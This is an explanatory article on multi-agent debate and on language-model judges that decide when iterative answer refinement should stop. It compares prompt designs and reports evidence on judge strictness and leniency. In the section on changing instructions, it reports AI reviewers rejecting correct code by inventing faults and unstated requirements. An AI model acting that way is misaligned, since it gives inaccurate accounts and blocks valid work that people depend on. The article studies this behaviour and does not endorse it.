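# Using a language model to decide when iterative answer refinement should stop

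## What does it mean for answers to converge?

Iterative answer refinement is a way to get better answers from large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program puts one question to several models, or to the same model several times, and collects the answers. It then shows every model all the answers and asks each for a revised one. The program can repeat this as many times as the budget allows. One common name for the method is multi-agent debate, and papers on it usually call each model, or each copy of one model, an agent.

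Most designs stop after a fixed number of rounds, which wastes computation on easy questions and may cut hard ones short, as Morandi argues in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026). In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), Ruan, Wang and colleagues found that three models needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on grade-school mathematics problems and 4.1 on competition problems.

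Refinement can stop once the answers have converged, but "converged" can mean at least four different things. In some systems, another language model decides whether the answers have converged, and it can be wrong.

### One loop on one question

Suppose three agents are asked which number comes next in the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. The series lists the primes, so the right answer is 13. The agents' first two sets of answers follow an example from Ruan and colleagues.

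Each agent first answers the question alone. Agents 1 and 2 skip a prime and answer 17, while agent 3 answers 13. These three are the candidate answers, meaning several answers to the same question that come from different models, different prompts or repeated samples of one model. The program pastes all three beneath the question, usually with the reasoning behind them, and sends everything to each agent with a request to try again. Agent 1 corrects its mistake and agent 2 keeps its answer, so the candidates are now 13, 17 and 13.

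Each pass of this sort is a round. Papers number rounds differently. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the independent first answers as round 1, while *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) counts them as round 0. "Three rounds" therefore means two revisions in the first paper and three in the second.

After each round, the program sends the question and the current candidates to a language model, called the convergence judge, and asks whether the answers agree well enough to stop. If the candidates are 13, 17 and 13, the judge should answer no, and the agents revise again. If the next round produces 13, 13 and 13, the judge answers yes, and the program takes a vote among the candidates and returns 13. This cycle of revising and checking is called the refinement loop.

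The vote affects the answer only when the loop ends with the candidates split. This can happen because designers usually add a hard cap, a maximum number of rounds that applies whatever the judge's verdict. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), most debates had a cap of five rounds, after which a separate moderator model picked an answer if the agents still disagreed. Designers can also set a minimum number of rounds. TUMIX, which runs 15 differently equipped agents on one underlying model, never runs its judge before round 2. The stopping rule consists of the judge's verdict and these limits.

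### Four meanings of convergence

Agreement means that the candidate answers within a round have the same meaning. Stability means that the answer no longer changes from one round to the next. A plateau in quality means that further rounds no longer improve the answers. Correctness is the goal, but the other three properties don't guarantee it.

Agreement, stability, correctness and quality can each hold while the other three fail. The cases below continue with the prime-number question. In them, agreement means that all three candidates give the same answer, stability and correctness refer to the majority answer, and quality is the share of candidates that are right.

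| What holds | Previous round | Latest round | Why nothing else holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 13, 13, 17 | 17, 17, 17 | The majority has just flipped, the share of right answers fell from two thirds to zero, and 17 is wrong |
| Stability | 17, 17, 15 | 17, 17, 13 | One candidate dissents, the share of right answers is still rising, and the majority answer, 17, is wrong |
| Plateau in quality | 17, 17, 15 | 15, 15, 19 | The share of right answers stays at zero while the candidates disagree and the majority moves from one wrong answer to another |
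| Correctness | 17, 17, 13 | 13, 17, 13 | The majority has only just arrived at 13, one candidate dissents, and quality is still rising |

Stability and the plateau are harder to separate than the table suggests. If no word of any candidate changes, its quality cannot change either. The two differ only because people measure stability on part of the material, such as the majority answer or the final line without the explanation above it.

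These cases are contrived, but most of the same gaps arise in real systems. Ruan and colleagues use a stopping rule with separate settings for agreement and stability. The first is the number of candidates that must match within a round, and the second is the number of consecutive rounds for which the matching answer must stay the same. With three agents and both settings at two, the loop ends after round 2 if the majority answer is 13 in both rounds. If the majority answer is 17 in round 1 and 13 in round 2, the count restarts, and the loop can end in round 3 at the earliest.

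It is less clear how often early agreement breaks down. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), only 2 of 500 questions lacked a majority answer before the agents had read one another's responses, but 76 lacked one after a round of debate. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports more stable agreement. Models debated whether documents were relevant to a search, and 96% of the 651 cases with consensus in round 1 still had it in round 2, with similar figures through round 5. The results are compatible because the second experiment followed only cases that already had consensus, and a choice between relevant and irrelevant gives the agents few ways to disagree.

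Agents can reach stable agreement on a wrong answer. In the relevance experiment, extra rounds did not consistently reduce the rate of spurious consensus. Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds, by which time 94–99% of the groups that started out split were unanimous and few agents still changed their answers. Yet in their three-round debates, all three agents gave the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often, depending on the model, than agents who reconsidered the question alone for as many rounds. Because of such cases, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separately measures how often split teams reach unanimity, how often the final vote is right, and how often the consensus is correct.

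A plateau in accuracy does not mean the answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the average accuracy of the TUMIX agents levelled off at about 32%, so most of their answers were still wrong when refinement stopped helping. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), which covers loops where one model drafts and another criticises, treats drafts no longer changing in meaning and measured quality no longer improving as two signals that need separate checks.

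A running loop can measure agreement and stability directly from the candidate answers. Checking correctness would require an answer key, which would make the loop unnecessary. Quality has to be estimated, and the estimates vary a good deal. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) had language models rate successive versions of advice to rice growers and compared their ratings with those of human experts. The best model came within one round of the experts' peak on 87.5% of the score series, while the worst, which had written the advice, did so on only 12.5%. Designers therefore ask the judge about agreement, which can be checked from the candidates themselves. Morandi states explicitly that the judge in such a loop is used only to measure, never to decide what is true.

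### Why ask a language model at all?

The prime-number question doesn't require a judge because a program can check whether three numbers are equal. A program can also compare the letters chosen on a multiple-choice test. Pitre and colleagues reduced every multiple-choice response to a single letter before making any comparisons.

Comparing even answers that are a single number or letter is harder than it sounds, because the answer must first be extracted from the text. *General-Reasoner* (2025) notes that a model may write out the chosen option in words instead of giving its letter, which a rule-based checker can fail to recognize. In a sample of 50,000 answers that one of Google's Gemini models had judged correct, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2%, and a language model trained for the purpose accepted 78.7%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such programs, reports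 that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35–58% in general science. When they accept an answer in mathematics, they are right at least 99% of the time. A refinement loop compares candidate answers with one another instead of with a key, but the operation is much the same, so a loop that relied on a rule-based checker would tend to treat answers that differ only in notation as disagreeing.

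Free-text answers are hard to compare. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) points out that majority voting works only where answers are easy to extract and normalise, which open-ended text rarely allows. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain that two sentences can share their words, their grammar or their meaning, and that users almost always care about the meaning. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The most common wording accounts for only half of its answers, but 90% of them have the same meaning.

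Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if each follows from the other, given the question. "Paris" alone doesn't imply that Paris is the capital of France, but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" They used a small classifier, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, to apply this test. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

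Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give reasons to doubt that ready-made tools can replace a large model in judging whether answers agree. They took correct answers, changed only the key fact, and used a standard text-similarity program to compare the two versions. It gave these contradictory pairs an average score of 0.91, where the maximum is 1. A classifier of the type that Kuhn and colleagues used made the opposite error, scoring pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." at only 0.29. Hoche and colleagues chose those pairs for their difference in length, so 0.29 describes a hard case, not a typical one. In a refinement loop, the similarity program could end the debate while the answers still contradict each other, and the classifier could prolong it after everyone has accepted the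 same answer.

Their own solution is a small model trained to compare answers in light of the question, so a large language model is not the only option. A large language model is convenient, though, because it needs no special training, can read the question along with the answers, and can weigh things that are hard to put into a formula. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) simulates a court whose members are all language models. After every round, the presiding judge decides whether the others' positions have come close enough in both content and rationale, without using a numerical threshold for agreement.

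### The judge's two errors

A judge that can only say "stop" or "continue" can go wrong in two ways.

| | Judge says stop | Judge says continue |
|---|---|---|
| **The answers agree in substance** | Right verdict | **False continue** |
| **The answers differ in substance** | **False stop** | Right verdict |

A false continue adds at least one unnecessary round. A false stop ends the loop while a real disagreement remains, and the vote then settles a question that further discussion might have settled better. Morandi frames the same choice as a statistical test whose starting assumption is that the agents have not converged. A false stop, which declares convergence when the agents have not converged, is a type-I error. Missing a real convergence is a type-II error, but this matches a false continue only loosely, because a firm finding of "no consensus" also ends the debate in Morandi's scheme.

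Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what "substance" means. Suppose two answers propose the same prison sentence for different reasons. If the judge compares only the answers, they agree, and another round would be a false continue. The presiding judge in *Agents on the Bench* must also consider the reasons, so another round may be right there. Under either meaning, the verdict can be right when the answers are wrong. If all three candidates give the wrong answer 17, a judge that stops the loop has made neither error, even though the loop returns 17.

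Figures on either error are scarce. Pitre and colleagues come close to measuring false stops. They found that groups treated different answers as equivalent in 55 of 3,211 failed debates. But they kept only debates that had run for more than one round, so their sample excludes any loop that wrongly stopped after the first answers.

A conservative judge accepts more false continues in order to avoid false stops, but the extra rounds can make the answer worse. Suppose the candidates are 13, 13 and 17, and a majority vote would return the correct answer, 13. The judge rightly sees a real difference and orders another round, in which the two correct agents switch to 17. The TUMIX agents lost ground in a similar way on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where their average accuracy rose from round 1 to round 2 and declined with further refinement. In the relevance debates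 of *Completing Missing Annotation*, going beyond two rounds pushed the unresolved cases toward a shared verdict of "irrelevant", which was often wrong.

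## How is a model asked to judge convergence?

The question in a judge model's prompt and the text supplied with it affect what the model can detect. Designers have chosen very different questions and texts, and one early system didn't ask its judge about agreement at all.

### Is there a solution yet?

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) has two models debate each other and a third judge the debate. This setup is meant to fix a weakness of self-reflection, where a model reviews its own answer and, once confident, tends to keep it even if it is wrong. In each round the debaters speak in a fixed order, so the second can attack the first's argument. The judge then reads the whole debate so far and returns "true" if there is a solution, which ends the debate, or "false" if there isn't. If the debate reaches its maximum length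 without a "true", the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

The debaters may still disagree when this judge stops them. One published debate is about how to translate a Chinese sentence whose verb literally means "eat up". One side proposed "Eat up an enemy division" and the other "Eliminate an enemy division". After round 1 the judge had no clear preference and let the debate continue. In round 2 the first side still defended the literal verb, so a judge looking for agreement would have had to order a third round, but this judge found the other side more convincing and ended the debate in favour of "eliminate".

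Liang and colleagues tested the system on 200 sentences with ambiguous words of this kind. It scored 82.0 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, while the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored 80.3 without a debate. They then had the judge extract an answer after every round, without letting it stop the debate. The score was highest after round 1, but still lower than when the judge could end the debate. They argue that most translations were already good after one round and that continuing the debate harmed them. The comparison also suggests that a minority of debates gained from a further round, since otherwise stopping every debate after round 1 should have worked just as well.

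A judge of this kind picks a winner, so favouritism can affect both when the debate stops and who wins. Liang and colleagues suspect that judges favour debaters running on the same model as themselves. When GPT-3.5-Turbo spoke first and GPT-4 second, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's translation 136 times out of 200. A GPT-3.5-Turbo judge chose it 114 times, so it too picked GPT-4's translation more often than its own model's. The GPT-4 judge's higher count may reflect skill rather than favouritism, because GPT-4 is the better translator and a stronger judge may recognise good translations more often.

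A tutorial for AgentScope, a toolkit for building multi-agent programs, still uses this format, with a nearly identical moderator prompt. The moderator fills in a true-or-false field called "finished" and a second field for the correct answer, which it can leave empty. The only guidance on the first field is the description "Whether the debate is finished", so the model has to decide what counts as finished.

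### The TUMIX loop

In TUMIX, Chen and colleagues ask the judge about agreement. The loop runs as follows.

1. All 15 agents, versions of one Gemini model, answer the question. One receives the bare question, others reason in text, write code or search the web, and nine can combine code with search. An agent may use its tools up to five times per round.
2. Every agent receives all 15 responses and must analyse the question step by step, list the points that need care, and put its final answer between triple angle brackets.
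3. From round 2 onward, the program sends the question and the 15 current responses to the judge. YES ends the loop, and NO starts another round unless the loop has reached its hard cap.
4. The program takes a majority vote among the last 15 responses, with Gemini 2.5 Pro picking out the most consistent answer.

The two-round minimum is there because Chen and colleagues had seen models stop too early.

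The paper does not make clear what a "response" contains. In the main text, agents share both reasoning and answers, but the heading of the published algorithm specifies only answers. The difference matters because 15 responses that all give the answer "13" can match perfectly only if they leave out the explanations. The judge is prompted to compare reasoning, which makes sense only if it receives the explanations as well.

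### The termination prompt, clause by clause

At the start of the prompt, the model must decide whether the answers show "clear and strong consensus" or need another round "to improve alignment". The stated purpose of another round is therefore closer agreement, and the prompt contains no instruction to check whether the answers are correct.

A sentence marked as important then directs the judge to continue if it finds any "differences in reasoning, phrasing, emphasis, conclusions, or interpretation of key details". A difference in conclusions is a difference in substance, and a difference in interpretation may be one, but two answers can differ in phrasing and emphasis and still have the same meaning.

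The prompt then gives the current round number, with a note that stopping before round 3 is "uncommon and discouraged" unless the answers are "fully aligned in both logic and language". Because the judge never runs before round 2, this note applies only to the call right after round 2. The judge can't check whether stopping that early is uncommon, because it has no information about other loops. Read literally, the note is also redundant, since the earlier sentence already rules out stopping in any round if the phrasing differs. Chen and colleagues may have expected the judge to apply a looser standard from round 3 on, but the prompt doesn't describe one.

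After the question and the candidate answers, the prompt gives the judge three instructions: identify any differences in wording, structure or logic; be "especially cautious about subtle variations in conclusion or emphasis"; and recommend another round if it finds "any ambiguity or divergence". The prompt contains no instruction to list what the answers have in common. The judge also writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Because a language model generates each word based on the text before it, the choice between YES and NO should therefore be based on text that includes a list of differences.

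The judge outputs YES if the answers are "highly consistent and finalization is safe", and NO if they need more refinement. The program uses only this one word. The prompt for the next round includes the question and the previous answers but not the judge's reasoning, so the agents never learn which difference, such as a shift in emphasis, led to the NO and should be removed.

The prompt is almost impossible to satisfy if read literally. Suppose three agents all answer 13 in the prime-number example. One writes that the series lists the primes in order. Another checks that 12 is divisible by 2 and moves on to 13. The third adds that the series leaves out every composite number. The agents don't disagree, but their reasoning, phrasing and emphasis differ, and any one of these differences is enough for a NO.

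With 15 agents, a full match is far less likely. If each write-up independently has a 90% chance of matching some common version in reasoning, wording and emphasis, the probability that all 15 match is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is 3.5%. These assumptions are generous, because one agent may have run a program while another quotes a web page. Reading one another's responses brings the agents' conclusions closer together, but each agent still writes its explanation from scratch, and asking for all the points that need care makes the differences that the judge has to look for more likely.

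The judge did stop loops, and cut the number of model calls by about half. So either it was given little more than the final answers, or it did not apply the prompt literally. The prompt contains three standards and leaves the model to decide which one to follow. The strictest is the absence of any difference. "Highly consistent" is weaker, and "clear and strong consensus" is arguably weaker still.

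### A score instead of a yes or no

Morandi has a Claude Opus 4.6 model judge convergence after every round. The model receives the question and each agent's latest position, and replies with a score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence rationale. The score measures how strongly the positions converge on the central claim, so a difference in emphasis that leaves the claim intact should barely lower it. Under the TUMIX prompt, the same difference calls for another round. The three explanations of 13 would probably score close to 1.

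A score also separates measuring agreement from deciding when to stop. The judge estimates how close the positions are, and a rule in the program determines whether that is close enough, so a designer can make the loop stricter without changing the prompt. But a score of 0.7 doesn't show what the agents still disagree about. One of three agents might have a different answer, or all three might have the same answer with different reservations.

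A judge's scores can also be used to select an answer. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), the program itself checks whether the agents agree, and the judge rates how well each agent argues, on eight criteria worth up to five points each. If the agents disagree after round 1, the program averages the ratings of the agents who gave each answer and selects the answer with the highest average. The agents then refine their arguments, and the judge rates them again. If all agents agree after round 1, the debate ends without anyone examining their arguments.

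### A moderator that never sees the problem

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of models to look for mistakes in another model's long chain of reasoning. Each juror reads the problem, the reasoning in numbered steps and the final solution, and lists the mistakes it finds. The jurors then debate their lists, with a language model as moderator.

On each turn, the moderator receives the latest part of the discussion, a record of who has spoken, and its own running summary of which jurors support which claims. It receives none of the material under review. It updates the summary, picks the next speaker, writes an instruction for that juror, and sets a true-or-false field that determines whether the debate ends. It should end the debate when a full round has brought no new substantive argument, when all jurors have explicitly agreed on everything, or when the jurors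 keep repeating the same arguments. The number of turns also has a hard cap.

Only one of those conditions requires agreement. A debate also ends if it stalls, and the final report then lists the dissenting views next to the consensus. TUMIX has no stopping condition for stalled debates. If two groups of its agents keep repeating opposing answers, a judge that follows its prompt answers NO every round until the loop reaches the hard cap.

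Wang and colleagues hid the material from the moderator because they expected that it would otherwise judge the mistakes itself and let that judgment influence which jurors it called on. It could then suppress a dissenter by never letting that juror speak. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same debates with a moderator that could see the material.

They did compare the debates with a simpler procedure, in which one model sees everything and merges the jurors' lists in one step. Debates scored 0.4 to 1.5 points higher on a 100-point measure that rewards finding faulty steps and leaving sound ones alone. But each score has a margin of error of about three points, and the two procedures differ in much more than what the model in charge can see. Swapping that model while keeping the same panel gave a more suggestive result. On two panels of openly available models,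 the swap changed the debate scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points and the merging procedure's scores by more than 6. A blind moderator may therefore have less influence on the outcome, although the discussion among the jurors could also explain the smaller change.

### What the judge cannot detect

| Design | What the judge must decide | What it receives | What it doesn't receive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
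| Liang and colleagues | Whether there is a solution | The task and the whole debate | Nothing relevant is missing | True or false |
| TUMIX (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the answers still differ | The question, the round number and the current answers | Earlier rounds | YES or NO, after written reasoning |
| Morandi | How closely the positions agree on the central claim | The question and the latest positions | Earlier rounds | A score from 0 to 1 and one sentence of rationale |
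| Wang and colleagues | Whether the discussion has run its course | Recent discussion and the moderator's own summary | The problem, the reasoning under review and the solution | True or false, with a reason |

A judge that is given only the latest round can measure agreement but not stability. Suppose the correct answer is 13, and three agents' answers change from 13, 13 and 17 to 17, 17 and 17. The TUMIX judge and Morandi's judge would both receive three matching answers, with no record that two agents had switched away from the correct one. A judge with the full transcript could check whether any argument prompted the switch. Morandi suggests such a judge as a possible improvement for multiple-choice questions but has not tried it.

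A judge that receives the question could in principle work out the answer and notice that all the agents are wrong, but Morandi's results give little reason to count on this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the judge's scores averaged 0.95 in debates that ended on a wrong answer and 0.93 in those that ended on the right one. The agents agreed almost completely in both cases, and the judge only had to measure agreement. The gap was wider on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the averages were 0.38 and 0.85, but Morandi calculated each pair of averages from only 40 questions. The agents later got about 94% of MMLU questions and up to 99% of GSM8K questions right. At those rates, 40 questions would include two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably no more than one on GSM8K.

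The moderator in *Reasoning Jury* cannot detect an error that all the jurors share unless their discussion reveals it. If every juror misreads step 14 in the same way, the resulting claim looks well supported. If one juror quotes the reasoning and another disputes the quotation, the moderator can't check it and has to send the jurors back to the text.

Of these four judges, only Liang and colleagues' has a task that allows it to reject a unanimous answer, because it is asked whether the debate has produced a solution. To reject such an answer, it would have to spot an error that both debaters had missed, and in most of the experiments the judge and the debaters were copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

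## Is the bias toward continuing in the prompt or in the model?

A convergence judge that calls for unnecessary rounds may be following its instructions. The TUMIX prompt calls for another round if there is any difference at all, which would push almost any model that follows instructions toward false continues. But the model may also have a tendency to continue, such as by finding fault with any text it is given, and that tendency would appear under a neutral prompt too.

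If the prompt causes the bias, removing its cautious sentences should reduce the same model's false continues. If the model causes it, the false continues should persist under neutral wording, and different models given the same prompt should show different amounts of bias. A proper test would need several models, at least two prompts, and a set of candidate answers that people had already labelled as agreeing or differing. No such experiment appears to exist, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, in which a model decides whether one answer beats another, whether a report is acceptable or whether a solution is correct.

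### Early stopping in TUMIX

Chen and colleagues report the opposite bias, observing that models "tend to be overconfident" and end refinement while further rounds could still help. When they let the judge stop after round 1, accuracy was lower than with the two-round minimum. They don't explain the prompt's cautious wording, but it favors continuing, as the minimum does, so at least part of the bias toward continuing is a design choice.

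Stopping too early in this sense means giving up accuracy, which can happen without a false stop. A judge could correctly see that all the answers agree after round 1, even though another round might have improved them. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, the agents often disagreed after round 1. The average agent got 21.1% of the questions right in that round, so all 15 agents can have been right on at most 21.1% of them. At least one agent was right on 51.9%, so on at least 30.8% of the questions the candidates included both right and wrong answers, and stopping there would have been a false stop. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the judge stopped after round 1 on such questions.

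The paper also doesn't identify the prompt under which models stopped early. If it was the published one, the judge stopped early despite the warnings, and its own tendency to stop must be strong. If it was an earlier, neutral prompt, the warnings may have fixed the problem. The experiments can't settle this, because none of them varies the wording. Some replace the judge with a rule that stops once the majority answer has lasted two rounds, or with a fixed limit of five rounds. Others change the agents or the way of selecting the final answer.

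Loops with the judge used 49% of the model calls they would have used without it. If the comparison is with the five-round version, and every round takes about the same number of calls, the average loop ran for about 2.45 rounds. No loop could end before round 2, so at least 55% of them must have ended in that round, where the prompt discourages stopping. On those assumptions, the judge stopped much more readily than its instructions would suggest.

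### Indecision is not a lean

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable a stopping decision is. Its system improves answers for use as training data. One model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, revises an answer and then compares the new version with the old one. The loop continues from the new version if the model prefers it and ends if the model prefers the old one, with a limit of ten revisions.

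To check the judge's consistency, Cayir and colleagues showed it each pair of successive answers ten more times, shuffling their order. On the first pair in a chain, the judge always repeated its original choice. Its consistency fell to 80% within the first four refinements. When it compared the last accepted answer with the version it had rejected, it repeated its choice only about half the time. They conclude that the decision to stop often becomes "more of a guess", probably because late revisions change so little.

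A judge that picks the newer version about 50% of the time may be choosing at random, or it may always be choosing the answer in the same position, which gives an even split because the order is shuffled. Neither is a bias toward continuing, which would produce a clear preference for the newer version even when the two are equally good.

How strongly the judge favors newer versions has a large effect on the length of the loop. Once the answers have stopped improving, a judge that chooses at random accepts one needless revision with probability 1/2, a second with probability 1/4 and so on, for an average of one needless revision. A judge that picks the newer version 90% of the time would accept nine on average if there were no cap. Cayir and colleagues ran their system on 78,000 queries, and most went through only one or two refinements, so there is little sign of a strong bias toward the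 newer version.

A convergence judge's prompt can turn the model's uncertainty into a bias if it assigns all doubtful cases to one side. The TUMIX prompt does this with the instruction to "err on the side of caution". A model that follows this instruction and can't tell whether two answers differ in substance will answer NO every time instead of half the time.

### The same instructions, different models

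The largest set of stopping decisions comes from *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models wrote second opinions on 190 difficult medical cases. Each model played a panel of up to five specialists, who first wrote separate opinions. The model combined these into a shared report, and every specialist then voted yes, or voted no with a critique and a proposed revision. If any specialist voted no, the same model, acting as moderator, considered the objections and could revise the report. The review ended when all specialists accepted the report, the moderator found nothing substantive to change, a revision repeated an earlier report, or five rounds had passed.

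Each model handled every case twice, once in free-form prose and once in a structured format, for a total of 3,040 reports. All specialists accepted 39.6% of the reports at the first review, 84.7% by the end of round 2 and 97.8% eventually. These rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Accepted at first review, free-form | Accepted at first review, structured | Accepted eventually, free-form / structured |
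|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.6% | 79.5% | 100% / 98.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3% | 54.2% | 100% / 99.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58.9% | 16.8% | 98.9% / 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.5% | 75.8% | 99.5% / 99.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 1.6% | 91.1% / 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 0% | 97.9% / 98.9% |

With Qwen3.5-27B, every specialist voted against all 380 initial reports, yet almost all of those reports received unanimous approval after an average of 2.5 rounds. Reviewers with a consistently high standard would probably have kept objecting to some of them. This looks more like a habit of always asking for one revision. However, from round 2 on, the specialists could also see the earlier reviews and the moderator's decision, which may have made them easier to satisfy.

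Requiring unanimity makes the reviewers look stricter than they are individually. GLM-5.2's specialists voted no 41.5% of the time on free-form reports, but only 17.4% of those reports passed the first review, because a single objection sent a report back.

A more serious problem is that each model reviewed its own reports, so a low acceptance rate could mean a strict reviewer or bad reports. Report quality probably doesn't explain most of the spread, though. A separate model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the final free-form reports from 0 to 3. Qwen3.5-27B, which accepted none of its initial reports, scored 2.45, while Qwen3-235B, which accepted three quarters of its own, scored 2.37. The reports were scored after revision, so Qwen3.5-27B may still have started with worse drafts.

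Tanveer (2026) removes this difficulty in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* by giving different reviewers identical solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Tanveer then gave its solutions to three models and instructed them to accept each one or reject it with a critique.

| Reviewer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
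|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reviewing itself | 35% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 4% |

Here strictness depends on the model, since nothing else changed. The exact figures are less certain. Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, so its true rate of false rejection may be higher than 2%. The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions. But these problems can't easily explain a gap of 18 false rejections to 1. The gap also contradicts the common expectation that models are lenient with their own work.

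### Changing the instruction

If strictness depended only on the model, changing the instruction would make little difference. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) varied both the model and the instruction. Six models could rewrite their own system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), test each new version, and declare at any time that no further change was needed. One third of the runs had no assigned goal, one third had the goal of making the model happier, and one third had the goal of making it better.

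Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs, but GPT-4o did so in only 1 of 9. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop, even though many of the changes only replaced one adjective or heading with another. GPT-4o treated nearly every change as an improvement, which would explain why it kept going. It adopted 243 of the 252 drafts it wrote, while Opus adopted 25 of 88.

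Stroganov concludes that stopping depends mainly on the model. For the four models other than Claude, however, the instruction mattered at least as much. They stopped in 9 of 12 runs without a goal and in 1 of 12 when the goal was improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt without a goal explicitly allowed the model to stop at once, and three of the improvement runs were cut off by a technical limit after 18 or 19 versions. Still, asking for improvement seems to make most of these models less likely to stop. The TUMIX judge's prompt contains a mild version of that request, since it presents another round as a way to "improve alignment".

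Requests to explain and repair faults have a similar effect. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs, some of them with a bug, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

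All five models rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest, on each of three sets of tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs (43) under the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% (120) under the longest prompt. From the shortest prompt to the longest, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from the same 26.2% but rose only to 36.0%. Adding only the request for an explanation had a less consistent effect, and it made one model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, slightly less strict on HumanEval.

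In the longest prompt, the model gives its verdict before its explanation, so the text of the explanation can't have caused it to answer no. The request for an explanation must have shifted the verdict by itself. The TUMIX judge lists the differences before giving its verdict, which could make the effect stronger, or weaker if writing them out shows how small they are.

Most of the faults reported in Jin and Chen's experiment were invented, but they weren't trivial. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48.2% claimed that the logic was wrong and 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, perhaps because the question was about meeting a requirement. A judge that follows the TUMIX prompt can choose to continue without inventing a fault, because real differences in wording are enough.

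Automatic checks can also reject a solution for its form. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checkers written by a language model and traces 119 wrongful rejections to their causes. In 35 of them, the checker rejected a representation of the answer that the task allowed. The examples come from checkers already known to fail, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Some prompts make fault-finding unavoidable. A critique prompt in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) requires exactly three flaws in every draft so that the model can't return an empty critique, which means that even a flawless draft would be given three. Training can have a related effect. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to find problems in mathematical proofs and added a second check, on the criticisms themselves, to reduce the number of imaginary problems.

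*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the closest test of strict wording itself, compares neutral and strict instructions for exam marking. The grading statistic it reports was higher under the strict wording for each of eleven openly available models, by a factor of 1.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 7.1 for Mistral-Small-24B. Because the effect can vary this much between models, a designer can't assume that the TUMIX wording would work the same way on a model other than Gemini.

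### Lenient judges

A large body of work suggests that models tend to approve work too readily, although the evidence so far might suggest that they naturally look for faults and that prompts strengthen this tendency. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A model that judged answers this way would rarely request an unnecessary round of refinement, but would also miss most of the necessary ones.

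Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 models, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid comments and accepting only 83.8% of the valid ones. Chen and colleagues ran TUMIX on two models, including this one, and saw refinement end too early. A model that is strict about whether a comment is valid apparently isn't always strict about whether a group of answers needs more work.

Newer models show the same split on mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) asked models to judge 888 proofs that experts had checked.

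| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs, while GPT-5.2 rejected a third of the valid ones. Kong and colleagues regard excessive acceptance as the main problem, but they note that models that are good at writing proofs may penalise minor issues. They deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary material. Several models were lenient even though they had to justify their verdicts, so asking for reasons is evidently not enough to make every model strict.

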